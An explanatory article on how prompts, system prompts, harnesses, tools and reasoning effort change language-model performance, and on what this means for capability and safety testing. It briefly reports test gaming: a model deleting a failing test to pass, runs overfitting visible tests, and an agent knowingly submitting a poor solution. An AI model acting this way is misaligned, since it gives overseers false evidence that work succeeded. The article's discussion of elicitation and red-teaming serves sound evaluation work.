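# Default use and configured use of language models, and what the difference means for measuring capability

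## One model, two ways of using it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by prediction. Its developer trains a neural network on a very large body of writing, and the training sets the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. A user gives the finished model some text, and the network computes the probability of each possible next fragment. The software around the network picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the answer is complete.

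A model's context is all the text and data available to it when it produces an output. This includes the user's request, the provider's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, attached documents and results that other programs have sent back. The output depends on both the weights and the context, so people only ever observe what a model does under some configuration. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, accordingly defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The report also distinguishes the model from the system that people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

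Default use means taking a model as its provider ships it, making a plain request and accepting the first answer. Configured use means deliberately changing the model's instructions, context, tools, control loop, running time or weights. These changes can make the same model do much more, though some make it do worse. The difference between the two uses has no settled name. Writers have discussed it as prompt programming, an elicitation gap, uplift, and capability overhang, which is the gap between what existing models can do and what people typically use them for.

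### What a user can change

From the outside in, there are seven things to change.

1. The request: the wording of the task, the format of the answer, and any worked examples that come with it.
2. The context: everything else the model has to go on, such as background notes, source files, search results and standing instructions.
3. The tools: programs that the model can call by producing a suitably formatted line of text, for instance a calculator, a search engine or a command line.
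4. The control loop: the rule for what happens after each output. The software may stop there, or put a tool's result into the context and run the model again. The software that supplies the context, runs the tool calls and applies this rule is the harness; Bengio and colleagues, like many others, call it scaffolding.
5. The running time: how much text the model generates to work on a problem before answering (its reasoning effort, often an adjustable setting), and how many separate attempts it makes.
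6. The safeguards: filters on what goes in and comes out, and the refusals that the developer has trained into the model.
7. The weights: a user can alter these by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen data.

The first five change what surrounds the network but leave its weights as the developer trained them, and most people who configure a model change nothing else. Changing the weights requires training data and either a copy of the weights or a provider that sells fine-tuning. Safeguards can belong to either group, since a filter is separate software while a trained refusal is part of the weights.

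Default and configured use are the ends of a scale. Someone who pastes a paragraph of background into a chat window is slightly past the default end, and a company that has built its own harness is much further along. Even default use involves some configuration, because the provider has usually put a system prompt into the context before the user types anything. This is a set of standing instructions that takes precedence over the user's request. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reports that most providers keep these instructions confidential, so users may mistake an effect of the system prompt for a trait of the model. Some products also offer personas and custom instructions, but these rank below the provider's own text, so users configure the product within limits they cannot inspect.

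The default also changes over time. Neumann and colleagues reproduce edits that xAI made to the system prompt of its "Ask Grok" feature on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. The edits deleted and added lines about politically incorrect claims and about independence from the company's stated views. Two people who tested the default a week apart that month could have tested different configurations, even if the weights had not changed.

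### One task at several settings

In this hypothetical example, a programmer's function for splitting a restaurant bill fails a test because three shares of a 10.00 bill add up to 9.99.

In default use, she types one line into a chat product, asking it to fix a bill splitter that loses a penny, and takes the first answer. Because the context contains none of her code, the model can only produce a typical bill splitter with a typical fix, which may be sound and still not fit her program.

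Next she states in the request that the shares must add up exactly and that no other function may change, and she adds the function and the failing test to the context. The model can now output a patch to her own code that gives the leftover penny to the first diner. She still has to insert the patch, run the tests and tell the model that the patch has broken a different test (for refunds, where the amounts are negative).

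A harness can take over this work. It gives the model a tool that opens project files and another that runs the tests. After every patch, the harness runs the tests, puts the results in the context and calls the model again, until all tests pass or ten rounds have gone by. In the first round the refund test fails. The harness adds the error message, including the negative amount, to the context, and the model's second patch handles refunds. She can also raise the reasoning effort, or start five runs in parallel and have the harness keep one that passes. None of this changes the model's weights or safeguards.

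Most of the improvement in this case comes from existing tests and from information that the one-line request left out. If the tests cover too little, the loop will stop at a wrong program that happens to pass them. If the harness allows changes to the test files, the model can also pass by deleting a failing test.

### The first statements, in 2020 and 2021

This observation predates chat products. In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside users submit any text to GPT-3, then the largest language model, and adjust a few settings. It did not yet offer them fine-tuning, so they could improve results by changing the text but not the weights. Gwern Branwen, a writer with early access, collected his experiments on a page titled *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* and described writing prompts as "a new kind of programming". He reasoned that the weights stay the same but the numbers passing through the network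 depend on the text, so a different prompt in effect sets up a different program. He pointed to tasks on which OpenAI's paper had reported poor scores. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 had scored below chance, but better prompting brought it above 70%.

He drew a rule from such cases: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling a model means having it generate an output. A commenter quoted the rule on 18 July 2020 in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter. Arram Sabeti made the same point in *GPT-3* (2020), arguing that a failure proves that the prompt did not work, not whether the model can do the task.

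Testing what a model can do is a search over configurations. One good answer shows that some configuration produces it, while a thousand bad answers rule out only a thousand of an enormous number of configurations. Gwern compared the careless tester to a psychologist who gives an intelligence test to a child who dislikes him and then reports the score as meaningful.

Gwern's best example is AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on GPT-3 that some people used to access the model indirectly. The researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested many questions in the game to find ones GPT-3 would fail. By Gwern's account, when Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. The game ran a version fine-tuned on adventure stories, cut the context to roughly the last 1,000 tokens (fragments of text), and answered the first custom prompt with the older GPT-2.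 But some of GPT-3's successes when asked directly may be luck, because outputs vary from run to run and the game would have answered some of the failed questions correctly on a second try.

Taken literally, Gwern's rule that what matters is "whether any prompt works" would credit a model with knowledge that the prompt had just supplied. Selecting among outputs raises a similar problem. Gwern reports that he generated three to five GPT-3 poems for each one worth showing, against 50 to 100 with GPT-2. That is a large gain, but the person who picked the poem also contributed to the result. Failure can be informative too. When Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones), the model's probabilities for the two answers stayed almost exactly at 50:50, however many worked examples he added. This does not prove that no prompt would work, but it is much better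 evidence of that than a single wrong answer.

The first formal paper on the subject, Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, followed in February 2021. Reynolds and McDonell argued that solved examples in a prompt improve GPT-3's performance mostly by locating a task the model has already learned, whereas the title of OpenAI's paper described the improvement as learning. A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so if they improve a translation, they must do it by making clear that translation is wanted.

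To test this, they had two smaller versions of GPT-3 translate French into English, with and without examples. They scored the translations using BLEU, which measures how much a machine translation overlaps with human reference translations. Higher scores are better.

| Prompt format | Solved examples | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
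| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Sentence introducing a "masterful" translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, labelling the two sentences "French:" and "English:" worked better than giving ten solved examples in OpenAI's format. Adding one example to the labels made the result worse, apparently because the model continued the example as if it were the start of a story. Under OpenAI's plain format, the model often failed by continuing with another French sentence, or with blanks for a student to fill in, rather than by translating badly. Reynolds and McDonell explain that such a model computes a probability distribution over the ways any writer might continue the text. A good prompt therefore leaves only the intended continuation plausible.

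The evidence covers only one language pair, and on the smaller model the bare labels did not beat ten examples in OpenAI's format. OpenAI had also published higher scores, 36.4 and 38.3, for prompts with 64 examples, which Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and developers have since trained their models to follow requests, so a plain instruction to translate now rarely produces more French. Reynolds and McDonell's finding about measurement still applies, which is that the published score for GPT-3 without examples was too low because of the prompt.

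### Whose use a test stands for

Evaluators now use the term "capability elicitation" for getting a model to perform a task as well as it can, in order to find out what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's score in default use and its score after a stated amount of elicitation. Under-elicitation is testing with too little effort or skill, so that the result underestimates the model's capability.

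Under-elicitation is a nuisance for somebody choosing a translation program, but it matters more in safety testing, where a low score may count as a reason to release a model. Much of the knowledge tested there is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Virology helps people who make vaccines and could help people who make weapons, and a description of a software flaw is as useful for exploiting the flaw as for repairing it. The subject of a question does not reveal whether the person asking intends harm, and a person who does may also be the one who takes the trouble to configure the model. A test in default use measures what a casual user would get from the model, which is a poor guide to what that person could get.

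The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can use to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories undertake to minimise under-elicitation, using nearly the same methods as those listed above: computing time at the moment of use, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk, and they must also match the expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolding or tools. These two requirements can call for quite different tests, because a lone amateur with a chat subscription, a well-funded group with its own engineers and a company's customers will configure a model differently.

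In practice, testers play the part of the user. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a red team as standing in for a human adversary. The red team attempts the harmful task on the evaluator's behalf, and its result sets an upper limit on what the adversary could achieve only if the team has at least as much labour and skill. It is harder to say what evaluators may infer from a less capable team's result, because of the asymmetry that Gwern described.

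Elicitation still doesn't account for the person using the model. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. An uplift study measures this by giving one group the model and another group, for example, only the internet. A model can score very well when experts use it but provide little uplift, because its actual users never find the configuration that works or because a search engine would have helped them just as much.

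## Changing the instructions

The instructions are the easiest part of a configuration to change, because rewording a request requires no software or access to the weights. Estimates of how much rewording helps range from nothing to half the benefit of a new model. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies changed different things. Some let people give the model information it lacked, while others only rephrased what it already had.

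### How wording changes an output

Every phrase in a request changes how likely different answers are. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. A friendly reminder, a formal notice and a threat to withhold rent would all fit the request, and the model will produce whichever kind its training has made most probable. If she adds that the boiler failed on 3 March, that she has phoned twice and that she wants a repair within fourteen days, most of those letters no longer fit. These details also give the model facts it could not have learned in training.

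Other phrases select a style. Asking for a formal tone or a limit of 100 words will change the vocabulary and the length. It may also change the content. For example, a very short letter may leave out the phone calls.

Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples in a prompt mostly showed GPT-3 which task the user wanted. Examples can also convey a standard that is hard to put into words. If a manager wants her messages sorted into urgent and not urgent, she can paste in ten that she has sorted herself, and the model's labels will then tend to follow her idea of urgency rather than an average one.

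Asking a model for intermediate steps changes how much computation goes into its answer. The model does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces. If it writes subtotals before the final result of a long calculation, they become part of the context, and the model can use them to compute what follows. If it starts with the final result, it has to do the whole calculation before writing that result.

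Wording can also suggest how difficult a task is. A question laid out like an exam, with marking criteria and an instruction to show all working, resembles texts where long, careful answers follow. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) measured the effect on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, using six pairs of prompts that set the same task in different framings. The exam-like framing lengthened the model's written reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes by more than a thousand. It also made the model worse at returning only the answer when instructed to, and accuracy improved little or inconsistently. Praising caution in the prompt helped somewhat more, modestly raising accuracy at high reasoning effort and reducing confident wrong answers. Praising competence led to shorter, riskier answers.

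### Step-by-step prompting

Two papers in 2022 popularized asking models for intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues included the reasoning in the solved examples in their prompts, where earlier prompts had given only the answers. Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added one sentence telling the model to think step by step. Both papers reported large gains on arithmetic word problems without any change to the models' weights. Earlier scores on such problems had therefore understated the models' abilities, much as OpenAI's translation scores had understated GPT-3's.

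The technique was less useful on harder mathematics. OpenAI recommended it in its advice to developers, and *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023) tested it on olympiad problems with the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The average rating rose only slightly. False statements and wrong computations became rarer, but logical errors became more common. Writing out the steps seems to have helped the model carry out a solution more than find one.

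Developers have since trained reasoning models to write out their working before the answer without being told to, so the 2022 instruction to think in steps is redundant for these models. The length of the working now depends more on a setting called reasoning effort than on a phrase in the prompt. The GPT-OSS-20B result suggests that further wording of this kind adds text more reliably than it adds correct answers. However, the result comes from a single model, and an exam-like layout is not quite the same as an instruction to think in steps.

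### What the system prompt has already settled

For a default user, the provider's system prompt has already made many of these choices. Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics:

- the role the model should play
- its abilities and areas of expertise
- its tone and the structure of its answers
- safety, security and the law
- the tools and other technical conditions it operates under
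- general values such as objectivity
- the quality of its responses

All seven topics appeared in prompts for both general products and single-purpose chatbots. The collection included nine prompts published by Anthropic, which averaged 11,714 characters, or about 2,000 words. Alongside a prompt of that length, the tenant's one-line request about her boiler would be a tiny share of the instructions.

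The collection is a rough guide to commercial practice. It includes 1,107 prompts that configure chatbots for one narrow use, and many of the others come from public repositories of leaked prompts.

Providers use system prompts to change a product's behaviour because editing text is much faster than retraining the model. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while it worked on a fuller fix. Within a few months, Anthropic's published prompts for Claude went from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic creative writing on those themes.

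It is less clear how much a system prompt changes what a model can do. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton business school, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) removed a system prompt describing the model as "a very intelligent assistant" and found no noticeable change in its average score on science questions. This is limited evidence, because that prompt was a single line of praise, while a provider's prompt may contain thousands of words about tools, formats and refusals. An evaluator who queries a model through a developer interface may omit the provider's prompt entirely, and so test a configuration that no user of the chat product has.

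Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 users, of whom 43.1% knew that system prompts exist, 45% had suspected something of the kind, and 11.9% had been unaware of them. The respondents were fairly heavy users (44% used AI systems at least daily), so awareness in the general public is probably lower. While 79% wanted some control over the system prompt, only 8% wanted to edit it freely. Most preferred more structured options, such as saved preferences or a choice of presets.

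### Separating a better model from better prompts

Some providers also rewrite the user's own words. By default, the developer interface for OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 first passed each prompt to GPT-4, which reworded it and usually added detail. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, by Jahani, Manning and colleagues in *Information Systems Research*, included this default as one condition in an experiment on prompting. The experiment concerns image generation, so its numbers do not carry over directly to language models.

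The researchers asked how much of the benefit of a better model comes from the model and how much comes from people writing different prompts for it. They ran two preregistered experiments with participants recruited through Prolific, an online panel. In the first, in December 2023, participants tried to reproduce one of 15 target images as closely as possible. In the second, in the summer of 2025, other participants designed a logo from one of 15 short briefs, such as one for a Vermont brewery logo that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. After exclusions, the experiments covered 3,750 people and nearly 37,000 prompts.

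The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three systems without saying which: DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 with the rewriting largely suppressed, or DALL-E 3 with the rewriting left on. Participants had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the systems kept no memory of earlier prompts. The researchers paid each participant $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

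The researchers scored copied images with a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. They generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. Logos have no target, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, pick which of two logos fitted the brief better. They converted nearly 21 million of these comparisons into a strength rating for each logo.

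They then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. If Q stands for average quality, old prompts are those written by DALL-E 2 users and new prompts are those written by DALL-E 3 users, the improvement splits into two parts:

Model effect = Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, old prompts)

Prompting effect = Q(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − Q(DALL-E 3, old prompts)

Added together, they give the whole difference between the two groups of users.

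| | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 1,893 | 1,857 |
| Gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share of the gain from the model | 51% | 92.7% |
| Share of the gain from changed prompts | 48% | 7.2% |
| Change in the gain when GPT-4 rewrote the prompts | 58% smaller | 3.2% larger |

(The shares do not add up to exactly 100% because the researchers estimated each effect separately.)

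In the copying task, changed prompts accounted for about half of a fairly small gain. In the logo task, neither the effect of prompting nor the effect of rewriting was statistically distinguishable from zero. In both tasks, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2, although nobody had told them which model they had. The share of nouns and adjectives stayed almost the same, which suggests the extra length was description and not padding.

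The equal split in the copying task depends on which of the two changes is counted first. The researchers also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2, and these did no better than the old prompts. If the prompt change is counted first, none of the gain is attributed to the prompts and almost all of it is attributed to the model. The half attributed to prompting therefore came from both changes together. Detailed prompts helped only when the model could follow the details, and anyone who upgraded the model but kept the old prompts missed about half of the improvement.

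Jahani and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to their goals. In the copying task, the participant could see the target and the model could not, so each accurate detail in the prompt gave the model information it lacked. A logo can take many acceptable forms, and the brief had already named the required elements. The rewriting hurt for the same reason: GPT-4 had not seen the target either, and the details it added often made the image less like the target. People with the rewriting on still did better than people with DALL-E 2, but this default, which they did not know about, removed more than half of the newer model's advantage.

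The logo result is the weaker of the two. People who judged about 19,000 pairs of logos often disagreed so much that their ratings were unstable, so the ratings from GPT-4.1 nano can't be checked against a reliable human standard. Both experiments cover only one upgrade, between models that are now old, and less than half an hour of practice. They do not compare trained prompt writers with beginners. The participants had no training in the task and improved by trial and error, so adapting a prompt to a model did not require special expertise in these experiments.

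### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Other research keeps the task the same and varies only the phrasing. *ProSA* (2024) summarises earlier work in which small changes to a prompt, or even to the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, moved scores significantly. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which relabelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models. If this sensitivity came from the models themselves, it would be a serious problem for anyone using or comparing them.

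Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring was at fault. In many multiple-choice tests, the scoring program looks up the probability that the model gives to each listed option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, instead of reading an answer the model wrote. For open questions, the program may search the output for a fixed pattern. Either method can mark a model wrong because its answer took an unexpected form.

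The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. It scored the answers with rigid methods where these applied, then had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the model judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with their average rank correlation, which is 1 when the order never changes, rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the rigid scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were stable under both methods.

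So a large part of the reported sensitivity came from the tests, but the paper's figures show that some of it did not. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, the rank correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50 under the model judge. The researchers also had people mark a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. All twelve templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The changes in verdict largely cancelled out, which is why the average score changed so little.

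Meincke and colleagues found the same pattern when they put every GPQA Diamond question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times under each wording. One wording began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question". Across the whole set, politeness made no detectable difference in five of six comparisons. On one question, however, GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher under one of these wordings, and on another question it was 63 points higher under the other. Nobody could have predicted which wording would do better on which question, and if a user tries several and keeps the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

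Telling the model how to format its answer made more difference. When Meincke and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o-mini. The difference disappeared when a question needed only a majority of correct attempts to pass. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent on questions they could already answer, without helping them answer others. Some of the drop may also come from marking, since a fixed format makes an answer easier for a program to find. The choice of pass mark mattered more. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate was 17.7 points higher under the majority rule than under the rule requiring 100 correct attempts.

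### Generic tricks and precise specifications

The later Wharton tests found little benefit from many of the phrases that prompting advice has recommended for improving any request. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) report in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* that threatening a model or offering it a tip had no meaningful effect on difficult benchmarks, although performance on individual questions again changed a lot.

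Role-playing instructions did no better, even though Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended them. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models expert roles such as "a world-class expert in Physics" and tested them on GPQA Diamond and on 300 questions about engineering, law and chemistry. On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved on a plain question for any model. On the 300 questions, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose gains included 8.9 points as an engineering expert. Matching the expert to the subject did not generally help, and a mismatch could hurt performance. When told it was an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts.

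Roles that implied ignorance, such as a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, often did lower accuracy. This asymmetry probably arises because developers already train these models to give the best answer they can, so a model told to answer as an expert is being asked for what it does by default.

It is harder to show that such tricks used to work and have become less effective. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Meincke says that people once assumed personas would help a great deal, "but it matters less today". The Wharton tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show a decline by themselves. Even in 2021, Reynolds and McDonell's prompt describing a "masterful" translator scored slightly lower on the larger GPT-3 than a prompt that gave only the names of the two languages. Emotional wording may still affect very small models.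 *Under Pressure* (2026) tested a version of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion weights. The model passed all the visible tests in 1 of 20 runs with a calm framing, and in 10 of 20 with a framing about approval. With a framing that applied pressure, it passed them in 8 of 20, but 3 of the 20 runs were cases of overfitting, where a solution suits the visible tests and not the hidden ones. Each framing had only 20 runs, spread over four tasks, so these figures are suggestive at best.

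These findings don't make precise instructions less useful. A benchmark question already contains everything needed to answer it, and researchers who study phrasing deliberately hold that content fixed. They can find out whether politeness or a job title helps, but not what happens when a request omits the deadline, the intended reader or the form of the result. The image-copying experiment came much closer to testing that, and the content of the prompt accounted for half the gain. Basil and colleagues advise organisations to work on task-specific instructions, examples and ways of checking the results, though they did not measure how much any of these helps.

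Precision probably matters more as tasks get longer, because a user can spot and correct a misunderstanding in a single paragraph at once but may not discover one in several hours of work until the end. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals who were early adopters of AI wrote instructions for a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. They gave the colleague the goal and left the method open. For the AI system, they wrote out steps, supplied background documents, and said when to stop and ask. One participant, who wanted ideas for a new product, gave the AI system everything in the colleague's version and added a daily report with five set questions. The participants expected a model to follow instructions literally and to keep working when something was ambiguous. They based this on experience with earlier systems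 and did not run their instructions, so the study shows how experienced users specify a task but not how much this improves the work.

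## Changing the context, the tools and the running time

A chat product that answers a single question may run the model once. An agent is a model that a harness runs repeatedly, as in the bill-splitting example. After a few hundred steps, the user's original request is a tiny part of the context, and the harness has determined most of the rest. Researchers who changed the context, tools or running time found effects ranging from no measurable benefit to a tripled score. The largest gains came from repairing harnesses that lost information the model needed.

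### The agent loop

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity wants an agent to match a year of receipts against the bank statements. The agent works in a loop, and each turn has five steps.

1. The harness assembles the context: the treasurer's instructions, a description of each available tool, and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model outputs a tool call, for instance to open the March statement with a file reader, and the harness runs that program.
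3. The harness adds the result to the context, whether that is the contents of the statement or an error message.
4. If the context is approaching the model's maximum length, the harness trims it. It can delete the oldest material (truncation), replace it with a summary (compaction), or start a fresh run that receives only notes and files from the old one (a handoff).
5. The harness runs the model again, unless the model has given a final answer or the run has reached a limit on steps, time or money.

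The treasurer can intervene at each step, and each step can fail in its own way.

| Step | What the user can change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the context | Files, background notes, standing instructions | A receipt is missing, and the model fills the gap with a plausible guess |
| Tool call | Which programs the model can call, and what they may alter | The call uses up a limited resource or changes the wrong file |
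| Returning the result | How much output to show, and whether to include errors | The useful part never reaches the context |
| Trimming | When to trim, and what to keep | The model repeats work because the record of it has gone |
| Stopping | Limits, and checks that the work must pass first | The run ends too early, or continues without improving anything |

Small error rates add up over a long run. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake, 100 steps will all go right only 37% of the time. Returning error messages and test results to the model helps because it gives the model a chance to correct earlier mistakes.

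METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes several such failures. METR is a research organisation that tests how well AI systems complete tasks on their own, and Claude Code and Codex are coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. One task limited how many times the agent could query a function. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results, so they never entered its context. In another run, it wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted the solution anyway. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user, although the test was fully automated and had no user.

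### What the harness lets the model keep

The clearest evidence on trimming comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human testers, not only on the share of games it completes.

GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, scored only 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to the harness. The model writes private reasoning before it acts, but the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters,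 the harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the model's early moves.

OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the model's reasoning and compacting older context instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move.

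OpenAI produced these results for its own model, and the headline figures don't separate the effects of the two settings. OpenAI also set the context limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, though it says the two limits are almost the same length for these games. ChatGPT and Codex already use both settings, so their ordinary users had a better configuration by default than the official test gave the model.

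ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve reasoning between requests and compact long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning effort on an unpublished set of games.

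| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the same weights, the best score on the Provider Adapter harness was 37 points higher than the best on the other harness. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.7 times as fast.

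People disagreed about which figure describes the model. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies because every model gets the same minimal interface, and it argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It had taken a similar position in the summer, when it replied to OpenAI's experiment that official scores exclude provider-specific settings, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. OpenAI argued that tests should match the way people use its models. ARC Prize now publishes both results, and says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

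Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW's own earlier coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW concludes that the 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model, but adds that any developer can use the features in question.

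The 62.7% figure can be compared with results for other companies' models, and it measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide what to write down. The 99.9% figure is better evidence of what Astra's weights make possible, because the adapter changes what carries over between requests and does not explain the games to the model. It is also closer to the human test in one respect, since people remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

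ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

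The harness probably affects the scores of other companies' models too, not only OpenAI's. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, a vendor writing about its own product, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's harness and 30.16% in the official one.

### Simple and elaborate harnesses

METR tested whether sophisticated commercial harnesses outperform its own simple ones, because sceptics had suggested that its simple harnesses led it to underestimate the models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

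One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, has the model take an action, see the result and repeat. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals so that the harness carries out only the best. Codex is a simple loop with a better file editor. Claude Code can also start sub-agents, which are separate runs of the model for jobs such as searching through code. Both commercial harnesses have much longer instructions than METR's, and their makers have tuned them for their own models.

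METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It used bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random many times and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance. Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been somewhat worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier checks on other Anthropic and OpenAI models had shown no major improvement either.

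Some features of the comparison could have put the commercial harnesses at a disadvantage. METR thinks a few changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might have helped them moderately. METR also used GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained for Codex. People normally use these products interactively and check the work as it progresses, but METR's tasks ran without human input. The token limit is less likely to have been a problem, because raising it from 8 million to 32 million for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

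The result does not contradict the ARC-AGI-3 figures, because METR compared loops that all worked, whereas OpenAI and ARC Prize compared a harness that discarded the model's reasoning with one that kept it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) similarly reports that sub-agents, persistent memory and a to-do list made no difference to accuracy on a set of open conjectures, compared with a basic ReAct agent. An offline library of mathematics papers made no difference either. Once the basic loop works, adding components does not necessarily help, and the best setup may depend on the model. In METR's preliminary figures, Opus 4.5 appears to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

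### Getting an agent to use its budget

An agent may also stop long before it has used up its budget. A small research group studied this in a June 2026 blog post, using an artificial task about poems. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a prompt for a smaller model, which generated the poems. A judge, also Opus 4.6, scored the poems according to hidden preferences, which the agent had to infer from the scores. Scoring a poem used one unit of a fixed budget, which ranged from 100 to 10,000 units.

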